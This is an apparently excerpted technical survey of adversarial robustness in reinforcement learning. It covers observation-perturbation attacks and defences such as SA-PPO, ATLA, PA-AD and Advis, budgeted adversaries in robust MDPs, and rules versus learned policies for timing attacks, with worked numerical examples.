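The agent is in one of two states, X or Y, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. It earns 1 for moving from X to Y or for staying in Y, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state at any time. Without an adversary, the agent should move from X and stay in Y, which earns 1 at every step and is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The table gives the values of four policies against a worst-case adversary.

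| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Move on seeing X, stay on seeing Y | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 10 |
| Always move | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 |

The policy that was perfect without an adversary now earns nothing, because the adversary always shows the wrong state. The other three ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them. To get the full 10 from Y, the agent must always stay, but then it earns 0 from X, where always moving would earn 5.26, so no policy is best from both states. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from both states.

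An agent with a memory can avoid the dilemma. If it knows where the episode started and its moves have predictable effects, it can ignore its observations and work out its position from its past moves. It then earns 10 from either state. Memory can also help in tasks that don't meet these conditions.

### A penalty for inconsistent behaviour

Since the adversary works by making the agent react to false observations, one defence is to make similar observations lead to similar actions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agent's loss of value is at most

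2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × D

where D is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false observation. A distance of 0 means identical probabilities, and 1 means no overlap. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward in any case. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 1%.

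It still suggested a practical method, SA-PPO, which adds a penalty for such differences to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used successor to TRPO. On a simulated humanoid, ordinary PPO's return was 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the most harmful of five attacks. SA-PPO's return was 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the most harmful one. The gain was smaller on Hopper, where the return under attack rose from 733 to 1,403.

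Zhang and colleagues also tried attacking the agent during training, perturbing its observations at half of the steps with a simple attack based on the agent's own value estimates. On Hopper, the resulting agent earned 174 without any attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. On the humanoid it earned 234. The attacks had prevented the agents from learning the task. Adding perturbations to training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, despite the more favourable results from RARL.

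### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Those attacks followed fixed rules. A year later, largely the same group trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, as the MDP result allows. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train both the agent and the adversary. The adversary can learn by running the agent and seeing the results, without access to the agent's network. On the simulated four-legged Ant, an ordinary PPO agent earned a reward of 5,687 undisturbed and 5,261 when random noise altered its observations. The strongest earlier attack, with the same limit on the size of perturbations, lowered this to 268. The learned adversary lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

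Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent jointly with this adversary. As in RARL, each side learns while the other is frozen, and in ATLA each turn lasts one update. The agent in RARL sees the true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP while the adversary is frozen. When a frozen adversary falsifies observations, several true states can look the same, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which earlier observations help to tell those states apart. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid with traps, where the adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The adversary repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. An exact solver then found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the adversary's effect.

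Exact solvers cannot handle robots, so ATLA uses an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The table gives each agent's return under the most harmful of six types of attack. The researchers trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
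| Hopper | 636 | 1076 | 976 | 1224 | 1772 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 2908 | 2213 | 3219 | 3239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2511 | 33 | 716 | 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3028 | 2170 | 2485 | 4806 |

The "penalty" in the last column is similar to the one in SA-PPO. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but by these figures it did worse on all four tasks. Adding memory improved ATLA on every task. An LSTM agent trained without an adversary was about as fragile as ordinary PPO, earning −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah, so memory only helped when the agent had false observations to learn from. Combining adversarial training, memory and the penalty gave the best results on every task. On Ant, where an observation has 111 numbers, most of the improvement came from the penalty.

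### Splitting the adversary into a director and an actor

An ATLA adversary has to output a complete false observation at each step. This is manageable when the observation is 17 numbers describing a robot, but very hard when it is the image on a game screen. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which splits the task in two. A learned **director** chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and an **actor** calculates a false observation that brings the change about. The actor does this by solving an optimization problem with the agent's own network, without any reinforcement learning.

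Suppose an agent in a driving game would brake with probability 0.7 and accelerate with probability 0.1. The director might choose less braking and more acceleration. The actor then searches the permitted images for the one that moves the agent's action probabilities furthest in that direction. If the agent is deterministic, the director chooses a target action. The director learns by trial and error which choices lower the agent's return over the rest of the episode. Choosing among a handful of actions is a much smaller task than choosing among all possible images.

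Sun and colleagues proved that this division still lets the adversary find an optimal attack, provided that the actor solves its problem exactly. Among the worst policies that the adversary could induce, at least one lies as far as possible from the agent's original policy in some direction. An adversary that always pushes to the limit can therefore find that policy by learning only the direction. In practice, the actor finds an approximate solution.

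The director can also plan ahead, which gives it an advantage over simpler attacks. Many of those just make the agent's best action less likely at each step, so they can miss a route to a much worse outcome. A planning adversary may let the agent take a fairly good action now if that action leads towards a trap.

On Atari games, PA-AD lowered scores far more than ATLA's adversary did with the same number of training steps. In Pong, Sun and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel by at most 0.0002, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. PA-AD reduced a standard agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while ATLA's adversary reduced it only to 20. In RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the score from 46,278 to 0, and ATLA's adversary reduced it to 43,615. The two adversaries' results are much closer in the MuJoCo experiments below, which are for ordinary PPO agents.

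| Task | No attack | Random noise | ATLA's adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 2101 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 5486 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5687 | 5261 | −872 | −2580 |

PA-AD did the most damage on every task except HalfCheetah. It needs access to the agent's network, which the agent's owner has but an outside attacker may not have.

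Sun and colleagues also put PA-AD into ATLA's training loop, a method they called PA-ATLA. Against PA-AD, the strongest ATLA agent earned a reward of 220 on Ant and 1,232 on Hopper, while the PA-ATLA agent earned 2,986 and 2,521. But when ATLA's adversary attacked on Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent earned 1,529 and the ATLA agent 1,772. On Hopper, each agent did better against the kind of adversary it had trained with, which resembles the overfitting that Vinitsky and colleagues found with forces.

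Like the adversary in RARL, all of these adversaries have only a per-step limit. They consider where a false observation will lead, but they don't have to limit how often they attack.

### Retesting with thousands of attackers

An agent's measured return under attack depends on how hard the testers looked for a good attack. The ATLA agent on Ant seemed to keep a return of 3,765 until PA-AD brought it down to 220. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers that differed in type, training settings and random starting points. Earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. The most effective 5% of PA-AD settings overlapped little across six defences, so a tester who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on another may overestimate the second agent's robustness.

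The table gives the lowest return of each method against all the learned attackers. Advis is the new method that Andam and colleagues propose.

| Task | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3796 | 343 | 1934 | 4111 |
| Hopper | 1129 | 869 | 615 | 1569 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 222 | 1624 | 2155 |

Training against a learned adversary looks much less attractive here, where a penalty for inconsistent actions did better than both ATLA and PA-ATLA on two of the three tasks. However, Andam and colleagues trained new agents for 2 million steps rather than retesting those from the earlier papers. They used small networks without memory and tested each method by itself, without adding the smoothness penalty to ATLA or PA-ATLA. Memory and the smoothness penalty were two of the features that had helped ATLA most. The comparison is therefore a fair test of adversarial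 training alone, but weaker evidence about the best available version of it.

Advis (adversarial importance sampling) doesn't train an adversary at all. It first calculates the range of actions that the agent might choose if its observation changed by up to the permitted amount. From that range it constructs a pessimistic policy, which makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the range allows. It then estimates this policy's return from episodes that the ordinary policy has already collected, giving more weight to episodes that the pessimistic policy would have produced more often. The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per step:

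weight = Π π_worst(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Finally, training adjusts the agent so that the estimated worst-case return rises or falls less far below the normal return.

Such products are unstable over long episodes. If every factor is 0.9, the weight after 40 steps is about 0.015, and if every factor is 1.1, it is about 45. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues reduce the problem by working with short stretches of each episode, using estimators with lower variance, and gradually raising the permitted perturbation during training.

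Advis adds relatively little training time. PA-ATLA took almost four times as long to train as ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, while Advis took about 1.4 times as long with a similar batch size. Advis performed somewhat worse in normal conditions, with an undisturbed return of 2,600 on Hopper compared with 3,555 for the smoothness penalty. On Walker2d, Advis did better when results were averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but the smoothness penalty did better when the average included more of them.

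WocaR-RL, a 2022 method also included in the comparison, is more directly relevant to timing. It estimates how much the agent could lose in each state by taking the worst action, and its published description gives states with a large possible loss more weight in the smoothness penalty. This would train the agent to be most consistent at essentially the decisive steps. But Andam and colleagues found that the released code omits the weighting, so WocaR-RL's earlier results cannot be evidence that the weighting works.

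### Perturbations that depend on earlier ones

All the adversaries above can change their perturbation completely between one step and the next. Some real disturbances build up instead, as when a sensor slowly drifts. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied perturbations that are coupled over time. Their setting is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximizes reward while keeping an expected safety cost below a threshold. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must obey

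‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ eₜ, where eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + β‖pₜ₋₁‖

The number β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.1, the adversary starts from no perturbation, and the first permitted change is 0.10. The permitted change grows to 0.11 at the second step and 0.131 at the third, so the perturbation can reach 0.10, 0.21 and then 0.341 over the three steps. A separate limit on the distance from the true state eventually stops the growth.

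With coupling, an early perturbation increases the change permitted later, so the adversary should start early and build up. An episode budget creates almost the opposite incentive, which is to wait.

TCRL, like Advis, trains the agent without a learned adversary. A network estimates the highest safety cost that could follow from each action, assuming that the adversary will always induce the action with the highest such cost. To determine which actions the adversary can induce, TCRL considers every observation within the fixed distance of the true state, whatever the previous perturbation was. The estimate therefore covers coupled attacks but may overstate their harm. TCRL also assumes that the attacker learns from the agent's past rewards, so it adds two training terms that make successive rewards less correlated and harder to predict.

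Xu and colleagues report that, on four tasks with coupled attacks, TCRL reduced the safety cost by a factor of up to 191 and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34. These are the largest improvements, and the first may look more impressive than it is because a ratio of costs becomes huge when the better method's cost is close to zero.

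## When should an adversary spend a fixed number of perturbations?

An adversary with an episode budget should perturb the agent when a perturbation now causes more harm than saving it for later. If the adversary knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, it can make this comparison exactly, using a method that Mannor and colleagues published in 2012.

In this model, every state has normal transition probabilities and rewards, plus a set of permitted alternatives. On a delivery route, the normal values might describe a dry road and the alternatives a flooded one. At each step the adversary, called Nature, sees the agent's action and then decides whether to replace the normal values with an alternative. It can make at most B replacements per episode.

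### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step, one state at a time, which works because the options in a state don't depend on earlier choices. An episode budget violates this condition, since an adversary that perturbs step 5 may have no perturbations left for step 30. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) showed that dynamic programming works in general only for "rectangular" limits, under which the adversary's options in one state don't depend on what it does in others.

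Mannor and colleagues restore the condition by making the number of perturbations left, d, part of the state. The adversary may perturb a step only while d is above zero, and each perturbation reduces d by one.

Let vₜ(s, d) be the agent's expected total reward from step t onward when both sides play as well as possible. It is zero after the last step, T. For any choice of transition probabilities p and rewards r at step t, define

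qₜ(s, d, a, p, r) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′, d), summed over the possible next states s′.

Then, writing p⁰ and r⁰ for the normal values,

vₜ(s, d) = max over a of min { qₜ(s, d, a, p⁰, r⁰), min over permitted (p, r) of qₜ(s, d − 1, a, p, r) }

The terms inside the braces represent the adversary's two options. It can leave the step alone and keep d perturbations, or make the most harmful permitted change and continue with d − 1. The adversary chooses the option with the lower value for the agent, and the agent chooses the action that makes this lower value as high as possible. When d = 0, the adversary can't perturb the step, so only the normal values are available. For a frozen agent, an average over the actions its policy might choose replaces the maximum over a.

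To prove that these choices are optimal, Mannor and colleagues split each step into two turns of a game. The agent chooses an action in state (s, d), and the adversary replies in state (s, d, a). If the adversary follows its rule, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so its best choice is the action with the highest value. If the agent follows its rule, the adversary cannot do better than to take the minimum on every turn. Neither side can gain by changing its policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium. The agent has no reason to randomize, because the adversary sees each action before replying.

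The running time is proportional to

T × B × |S| × |A| × (|S| + M)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and M is the work needed to find the most harmful alternative for one state and action. If M is small, the budget multiplies the cost of solving the ordinary MDP by roughly B. With 40 steps, 1,000 states and B = 4, the table has 40 × 1,000 × 5 = 200,000 entries, which is easy for a computer. A table is impossible when the state is a screen image or a long text, so adversaries in such tasks use a neural network that receives the remaining budget as an input.

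### What a saved perturbation is worth

Suppose a frozen agent is at step 2 and the adversary has one perturbation left. Using it now would lower the agent's chance of success by 0.30. Using it at step 3 would lower that chance by 0.60, but the episode has only a 0.4 probability of reaching step 3. The expected reduction from waiting is therefore 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24, so the adversary should perturb now. The two choices would be equally good if the probability of reaching step 3 were 0.5, and waiting would be better if it were higher.

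The adversary can use the same calculation to account for later opportunities. Suppose the episode continues from step 3 to step 4 with probability 0.8, and a fault at step 4 would do 0.90 damage. At step 3 the adversary should wait, because the expected damage from waiting is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, more than the 0.60 from acting immediately. The probability of reaching step 3 is 0.4, so saving the perturbation at step 2 gives an expected damage of 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288. This is slightly less than the 0.30 from using it immediately, so the adversary should use it at step 2.

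The recursion gives a general rule for perturbations that reduce the present reward by h without changing where the agent goes next. The adversary should strike when

h > Σ p⁰(s′ | s, a) [vₜ₊₁(s′, d − 1) − vₜ₊₁(s′, d)], summed over the possible next states s′.

The right-hand side is the value of saving a perturbation, which is how much lower the agent's expected future reward is when the adversary has d perturbations left instead of d − 1. This value is zero at the last step, so an adversary with perturbations left should use one there if doing so would lower the agent's reward.

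A second perturbation can be worth more than the first. If an agent has a main tool and a backup, breaking either one alone may do no harm, but breaking both makes the task impossible. An adversary that ranks steps by the harm of a single fault would miss this attack. The full recursion finds it because it computes the value of the whole future for each possible remaining budget.

Control engineers had already found a similar rule for jamming. *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* (2010) solves a game in which a jammer can block the link between a controller and a machine only a limited number of times. The jammer acts when the machine's state exceeds a threshold. This threshold depends on the current time step and on the jamming so far, as Gupta, Langbort and Başar explain in *One-Stage Control Over an Adversarial Channel with Finite Codelength*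 (2011).

In a simplified version, the jammer's threshold for acting falls as the end approaches. Suppose normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ moves the machine off target at each step, and the controller corrects the whole error unless the jammer blocks it. If damage is measured as squared error, blocking the correction of an error x adds x² to the damage. A jammer with one action left should act at its last opportunity whatever the error. One opportunity earlier, waiting would add σ² on average, so it should act only on errors larger in magnitude than σ. The threshold is about 1.22σ with three opportunities left and about 1.36σ with four.

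### An agent that can see the budget shrink

If an agent knows how many perturbations the adversary has left, the threat of an unused one can itself harm the agent. Suppose an agent makes two deliveries and chooses a fast or a safe road for each. The adversary can cause one flood, which affects only the fast road. The table gives the agent's reward for each delivery.

| Delivery | Fast road, dry | Fast road, flooded | Safe road |
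|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 7 |

On the second delivery, the agent takes the fast road and earns 10 if the flood has already happened. Otherwise, the fast road could earn nothing, so the agent takes the safe road and earns 7. If the agent takes the fast road on the first delivery, it earns 10 + 7 = 17 in total if the adversary waits and 6 + 10 = 16 if it strikes. The adversary therefore strikes at once, and the agent earns 16. Taking the safe road first would guarantee only 12.

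A saved flood is worth 3 points to the adversary here, even though the adversary would never get to use it, because the threat makes the agent take the 7-point road instead of the 10-point one. A frozen agent that ignores the budget doesn't take such precautions, so a saved perturbation can hurt it only if the adversary eventually uses it.

The agent earns less if it plans for the wrong number of floods. If it ignores the danger and always takes the fast road, the adversary saves its flood for the second delivery and the agent earns only 10. If it prepares for a flood on both deliveries, it takes the fast road and then the safe one, which guarantees 13. The optimal policy guarantees 16 because the agent stops being cautious once the adversary has used its flood.

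This requires the agent to know that the flood has happened. If it found out only after both deliveries, its best plan would be to take the fast road first and then take it again with probability 0.4. That guarantees an average of 14.2, or 1.8 less than it could earn with the information.

Grand-Clément stresses in the 2026 lecture notes that Mannor and colleagues' solution depends on the agent knowing how many perturbations have occurred. Without that number, the agent cannot follow the optimal policy. But it usually sees only which state it reaches, and a bad result may be ordinary bad luck. Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which the agent can work out the number. In one, there is an outside signal, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see. In the other, the perturbation produces results that almost never occur under normal conditions.

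### Why targets fixed in advance are harder to compute

In Mannor and colleagues' non-adaptive model, the adversary chooses in advance at most B states to perturb. These states stay perturbed on every visit, and the agent doesn't learn which they are. Although this adversary cannot react to anything, finding the agent's best policy against it is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

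Choosing the best set of perturbations is hard because changing the transitions in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others, so the harm from a set is not the sum of the separate harms. With 100 states and B = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. In the adaptive model, the adversary decides one step at a time, knowing what has already happened, so the recursion does not have to compare whole sets.

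The non-adaptive problem becomes tractable if perturbations can change only rewards. The harm from perturbing a state is the expected number of visits to it times the reward lost per visit, so for a given policy the adversary does the most harm by perturbing the B states with the largest products. Mannor and colleagues proved that the agent's best policy can be found in polynomial time, though it may have to be random.

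An agent can limit the damage from an adversary by choosing its actions at random. In an example from *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024), the agent chooses between two actions, and the adversary can remove the reward of one outcome. Any deterministic policy gets 0 in the worst case, while tossing a coin gets 1/2 on average.

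If the agent must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard even with two stages and an adversary that can change only one reward. The proof uses a task in which chance puts the agent in one of many intermediate states, and its policy determines which end state follows. The adversary removes the reward of the end state that the agent is most likely to reach, so the agent does best by spreading the probability evenly across the end states. Deciding whether it can do so amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into groups with equal sums, which is a well-known hard problem.

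For this two-stage case, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. For longer episodes with several changed rewards, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction unless P = NP. If transitions can change as well, deciding whether any policy guarantees more than zero reward is NP-hard, even with a budget of two.

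These results cover the hardest cases, and an approximate method may still do well on typical ones. But a researcher who wants to compute the exact worst case has reason to let the adversary react to the episode and let the agent see past perturbations, because giving both sides more information makes the calculation easier.

### From a failure rate to a budget

A researcher who knows how often failures happen can use that rate to choose B. Let μ be the expected number of failures in an episode, and let δ be the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget. Mannor and colleagues proved that, if failures at different steps are independent, their number is at most

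B = μ + (L/3) × [1 + √(1 + 18μ/L)], where L = ln(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 steps with a failure rate of 2%, μ is 2, and at 95% confidence L is about 3.0. The bound is then about 6.6, which gives a budget of six, just as it did for 40 steps at 5%. The exact binomial calculation gives five, because the chance of four or fewer failures is 94.9%, just short of the target. The formula also works when the failure probability differs from step to step.

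The safety margin shrinks relative to the expected number of failures, μ, as episodes get longer. With 1,000 steps at the same rate, μ is 20 and the bound is about 32, which is 1.6 times μ, compared with 3.3 times for 100 steps.

Unless failures are independent, a researcher can't tell from the average failure rate how often episodes will exceed the budget. Suppose one episode in five has an outage that causes ten failures, and the other four have none. The average is still two failures per 100 steps, but 20% of episodes exceed a budget of six. The researcher therefore also needs to know whether failures come in clusters.

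Mannor and colleagues tested budgets in a simulated shop that holds up to 20 items and orders stock each day for 100 days. About ten customers arrive on a normal day, and each pays 50 for an item that costs the shop 5. Storing n items costs 2n² a day, and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². The perturbation is a rush, a day when 20 customers arrive. The researchers calculated the best ordering policy for different budgets of rushes. They then ran 100,000 simulations in which rushes came at random, and repeated the test for three rush probabilities.

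With a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one optimized with knowledge of the rushes. Planning for no rushes or for one every day did worse. The shop's costs may explain why planning for a rush every day did worse. Keeping 20 items instead of 10 raises the daily storage cost from 200 to 800. On the day of a rush, the extra items avoid a penalty of 700 and bring in 500 in sales, so they cover their storage cost on average only if the chance of a rush is at least about 50%.

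The theorem would give a larger budget than the expected number, since it covers 95% of episodes and not just the average one. A budget near the expected number can be enough for the simulation, which measured average reward under random rushes, because these do less harm than well-placed ones. An agent that must withstand a real adversary, or nearly every run of bad luck, needs the larger budget.

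The shop example also shows that perturbations can be hard to recognize. A normal day brings 20 or more customers about 0.35% of the time, so roughly 29% of 100-day runs contain at least one normal day that looks like a rush. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting such days as perturbations and giving the adversary one or two extra perturbations in the calculation.

### Budgets that are not simple counts

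Some environments deviate slightly at every step and severely only occasionally. A count would treat both kinds of deviation alike, so Mannor and colleagues also let a deviation use a fraction of a perturbation. Suppose a tool normally fails with probability 0.02, and the adversary may raise this to up to 0.22. Raising it to 0.07 is a quarter of the largest permitted change, so it uses 0.25 of a perturbation. The remaining budget is then no longer a whole number, and the recursion must approximate it on a grid.

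In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the method to other limits that link one step to another. Here k is the largest number of different sets of future options that the adversary's past choices can leave open. A budget of B perturbations per episode gives k = B + 1, because the adversary can have anywhere from 0 to B perturbations left. Separate budgets of four timeouts and two wrong answers would give k = 5 × 3 = 15. The enlarged problem has at most k times as many states as the original, so it stays manageable while k is small. Grand-Clément notes that some limits fit this description only with a very large k.

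Some perturbations use more of the budget than others. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* covers several attackers with separate budgets, who spend different amounts to mislead different agents. Its dynamic program includes each attacker's remaining budget in the state. In a five-step simulation with two attackers and two agents, the agents earned 61% as much reward under the optimal attack as under random attacks, and 51% as much as with no attack. This is weak evidence for the value of timing, because one attacker had a budget of 10 and spent 1 per attack, enough to attack both agents at all five steps. The random attackers also chose their false observations at random, which would have weakened their attacks whatever the timing.

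### Optimal attacks and defences

An adversary that falsifies a frozen agent's observations faces an ordinary MDP. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended this result in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* to adversaries that can also change the environment's state, the agent's action or its reward, in any combination. They divide each step into four stages, one for each kind of change. The adversary's own state consists of the environment's state and whatever has happened so far within the step.

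The resulting MDP is only polynomially larger than the original if the environment has a finite number of possible rewards or the adversary cannot alter them. The adversary can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. If it doesn't know the environment or the agent's policy, it can learn the attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

Attacking an agent with memory takes more computation, because the adversary's state must include everything the agent remembers. An agent that remembers its last six observations, with ten possible values each, has a million possible memories. The computation is guaranteed to be polynomial in the size of a table listing the agent's behaviour for every memory, but that table can be enormous.

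McMahan and colleagues restrict what the adversary may do at each stage but don't study a budget for the whole episode. Because their restrictions may depend on the current state, a budget is easy to add by including d, the number of perturbations left, in the environment's state and forbidding any change when d reaches zero. For a budget of B perturbations, this multiplies the number of states by B + 1, so an optimal attack can still be computed in polynomial time.

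An optimal defence is harder to compute than an optimal attack. McMahan and colleagues define the best defence as the policy with the highest value when the adversary knows the policy and attacks it optimally. If the adversary can falsify observations, computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, including when both sides use memoryless policies. Even against one fixed attack, the agent then faces a partially observable MDP, which is hard to solve.

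If the adversary cannot stop the agent from seeing the true state, the agent can compute its best defence in polynomial time for episodes of limited length. As in Mannor and colleagues' model, the adversary responds after seeing each action, so the agent can work backwards from the end of the episode and does not need to randomise its actions.

They demonstrated both calculations on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. The agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for each step on which it entered or stayed at the goal, and lost 20 each time it entered lava. Its best route took 18 steps and earned 3. The adversary could act any number of times, but only in two unguarded regions. It reduced the total reward to 0 by moving the agent to different cells, to −100 by falsifying observations, and to −160 by replacing actions. The defended agent avoided both regions and still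 earned 3, because the grid happened to have another 18-step route that ran between them.

If the adversary has a fixed number of perturbations per episode, the polynomial-time defence would still apply as long as the agent could see how many were left. If that number is hidden, the agent doesn't see the full state, even when its observations are accurate, so the guarantee no longer holds.

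## Do learned attack times beat simple rules?

The exact recursion is impractical when the state is a game screen, so the first researchers to limit attacks on Atari agents used simple rules. They computed a score for each step from the agent's network and attacked when the score passed a threshold. Later work trained adversaries to choose the steps. On Atari, a learned adversary did far more damage than the rules while attacking the same share of steps. On control tasks, the results were closer, and a blind schedule sometimes beat the learned adversary.

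### Two rules from 2017

Lin and colleagues posed the choice of at most B steps as an optimization problem but did not try to solve it exactly. They used a shortcut that scores each state by how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

The adversary attacks whenever the score c(s) is at least β. If the agent's three actions have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the score is 0.88. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is only 0.1, and the choice presumably matters little. Some of the agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues gave each action a probability proportional to e^Q. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the score is 0.46, and with a difference of 10 it is almost 1, so a suitable threshold depends on the scale of the rewards.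 The rule doesn't enforce B, so the researcher adjusts β until the number of attacks is about right.

Once the rule selects a step, the adversary alters the image so that the agent takes its least preferred action. In five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much, on average, as attacking every step. The adversary could therefore skip most steps without doing less damage. But Lin and colleagues did not compare their rule with random timing at the same rate, so the result does not show that the rule chose steps better than chance.

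In the same year, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) proposed attacking when the agent's estimate of V(s) is high, because the agent is then probably close to a reward. Kos and Song tested this only in Pong, with a threshold of 1.4, but they did compare it with a blind schedule that perturbed every tenth frame. The rule did much more damage with about 120 perturbations per episode than the schedule did with about 125. They also found that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in the frames between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. An adversary can therefore reduce its computation much more easily than the number of frames it perturbs.

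The two rules can disagree. When the ball has passed the opponent's paddle in Pong, the agent is about to score whatever it does, so the value is high but a perturbation would be wasted. The preference rule should avoid attacking then, because no action is much better than another. However, Q-values assume that the agent follows its own policy from the next step on, and an adversary with perturbations left may prevent that.

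### A tree in which both rules fail

Yu, Chen and Lin (2023), in *Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents*, built a small task in which this weakness makes both rules fail. The agent moves left or right three times and gets a reward only after the last move.

| First move | Second move | Reward if the third is left | Reward if the third is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | −1 |
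| Left | Right | 0.99 | −1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | −10 |

The agent has the correct Q-values for a discount factor of 0.9. Both first moves are worth 0.81, and it happens to choose left. It then goes left twice more and earns a reward of 1. The adversary has a budget of B = 2, so it can reverse any two of the three moves.

The agent's highest Q-value is 0.81 at the first move, 0.9 at the second and about 1 at the third, so the value rule selects the second and third moves for attack. The preference rule selects the same two, because the agent has no preference at the first move, a tiny one at the second (0.9 against 0.891) and a strong one at the third. Under either rule, the agent goes left, right, right and ends with −1.

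The best plan is to reverse the first and third moves. The first reversal puts the agent on the right side of the tree, where it chooses to go right again because it expects to earn 1. Reversing the third move then gives it −10.

The first reversal does not hurt the agent by itself, because both first moves are worth 0.81. It helps the adversary only because the next perturbation then takes 11 points from the agent instead of 2. A score that measures the harm of a single mistake cannot reflect this. The rules also waste one of their two attacks, since reversing the third move alone would also have given −1. The exact recursion finds the best plan because it accounts for the perturbation left after the first move, which can hold the agent to −1 on the left side of the tree and to −10 on the right.

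Yu and colleagues also prove that both rules fail against an agent whose Q-values rank actions in reverse, so it always picks the worst one. This is a weaker argument for learning attack times, because such an agent already earns the lowest possible return and a learned adversary could do no better than leave it alone.

### Training an adversary to choose the steps

To find attacks like the one in the tree without knowing the transition probabilities, Yu and colleagues train a second policy by reinforcement learning. The agent is frozen, and the adversary faces this MDP:

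- The states are those of the agent's environment.
- The adversary's action b is 1 to attack or 0 to do nothing.
- If b = 1, an existing method perturbs the observation. The agent then chooses its action, and the environment moves on as usual.
- The adversary's reward is −r − λb, where r is the agent's reward and λ is the attack price.

The adversary learns only when to attack, and a separate procedure makes the perturbations, so the method works with any kind of perturbation. The adversary also needs no hand-designed score. In the tree, an adversary with λ = 1 or λ = 0.1 learned to reverse the first and third moves, while one with λ = 10 learned never to attack.

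### Is a price equivalent to a budget?

Yu and colleagues started from a cap on the number of attacks in an episode but trained with a penalty for each attack instead. They justify this with a proposition that every penalty has a corresponding budget with the same optimal solutions, and vice versa, provided that the budget makes a difference. The proof covers only a limit on the average number of attacks.

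The proof by Yu and colleagues builds on a theorem in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019), which concerns expected costs and lets the learner choose at random among policies. Yu and colleagues describe an adversary by how often, on average, it makes each choice in each state. The agent's expected return and the expected number of attacks are both sums over these frequencies, so the task becomes a linear program, and the standard theory of linear programs gives a penalty per attack that matches the constraint. But the proof limits only the expected number of attacks to B. The frequencies are the same whether two attacks fall in one episode or in different ones, so they cannot express a cap that holds in every episode.

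Their own tree is a counterexample to the stronger claim. The next table gives the best result for each number of attacks. The adversary's score is the negative of the agent's return, minus λ for each attack.

| Attacks | Agent's return | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 − λ |
| 2 | −10 | 10 − 2λ |

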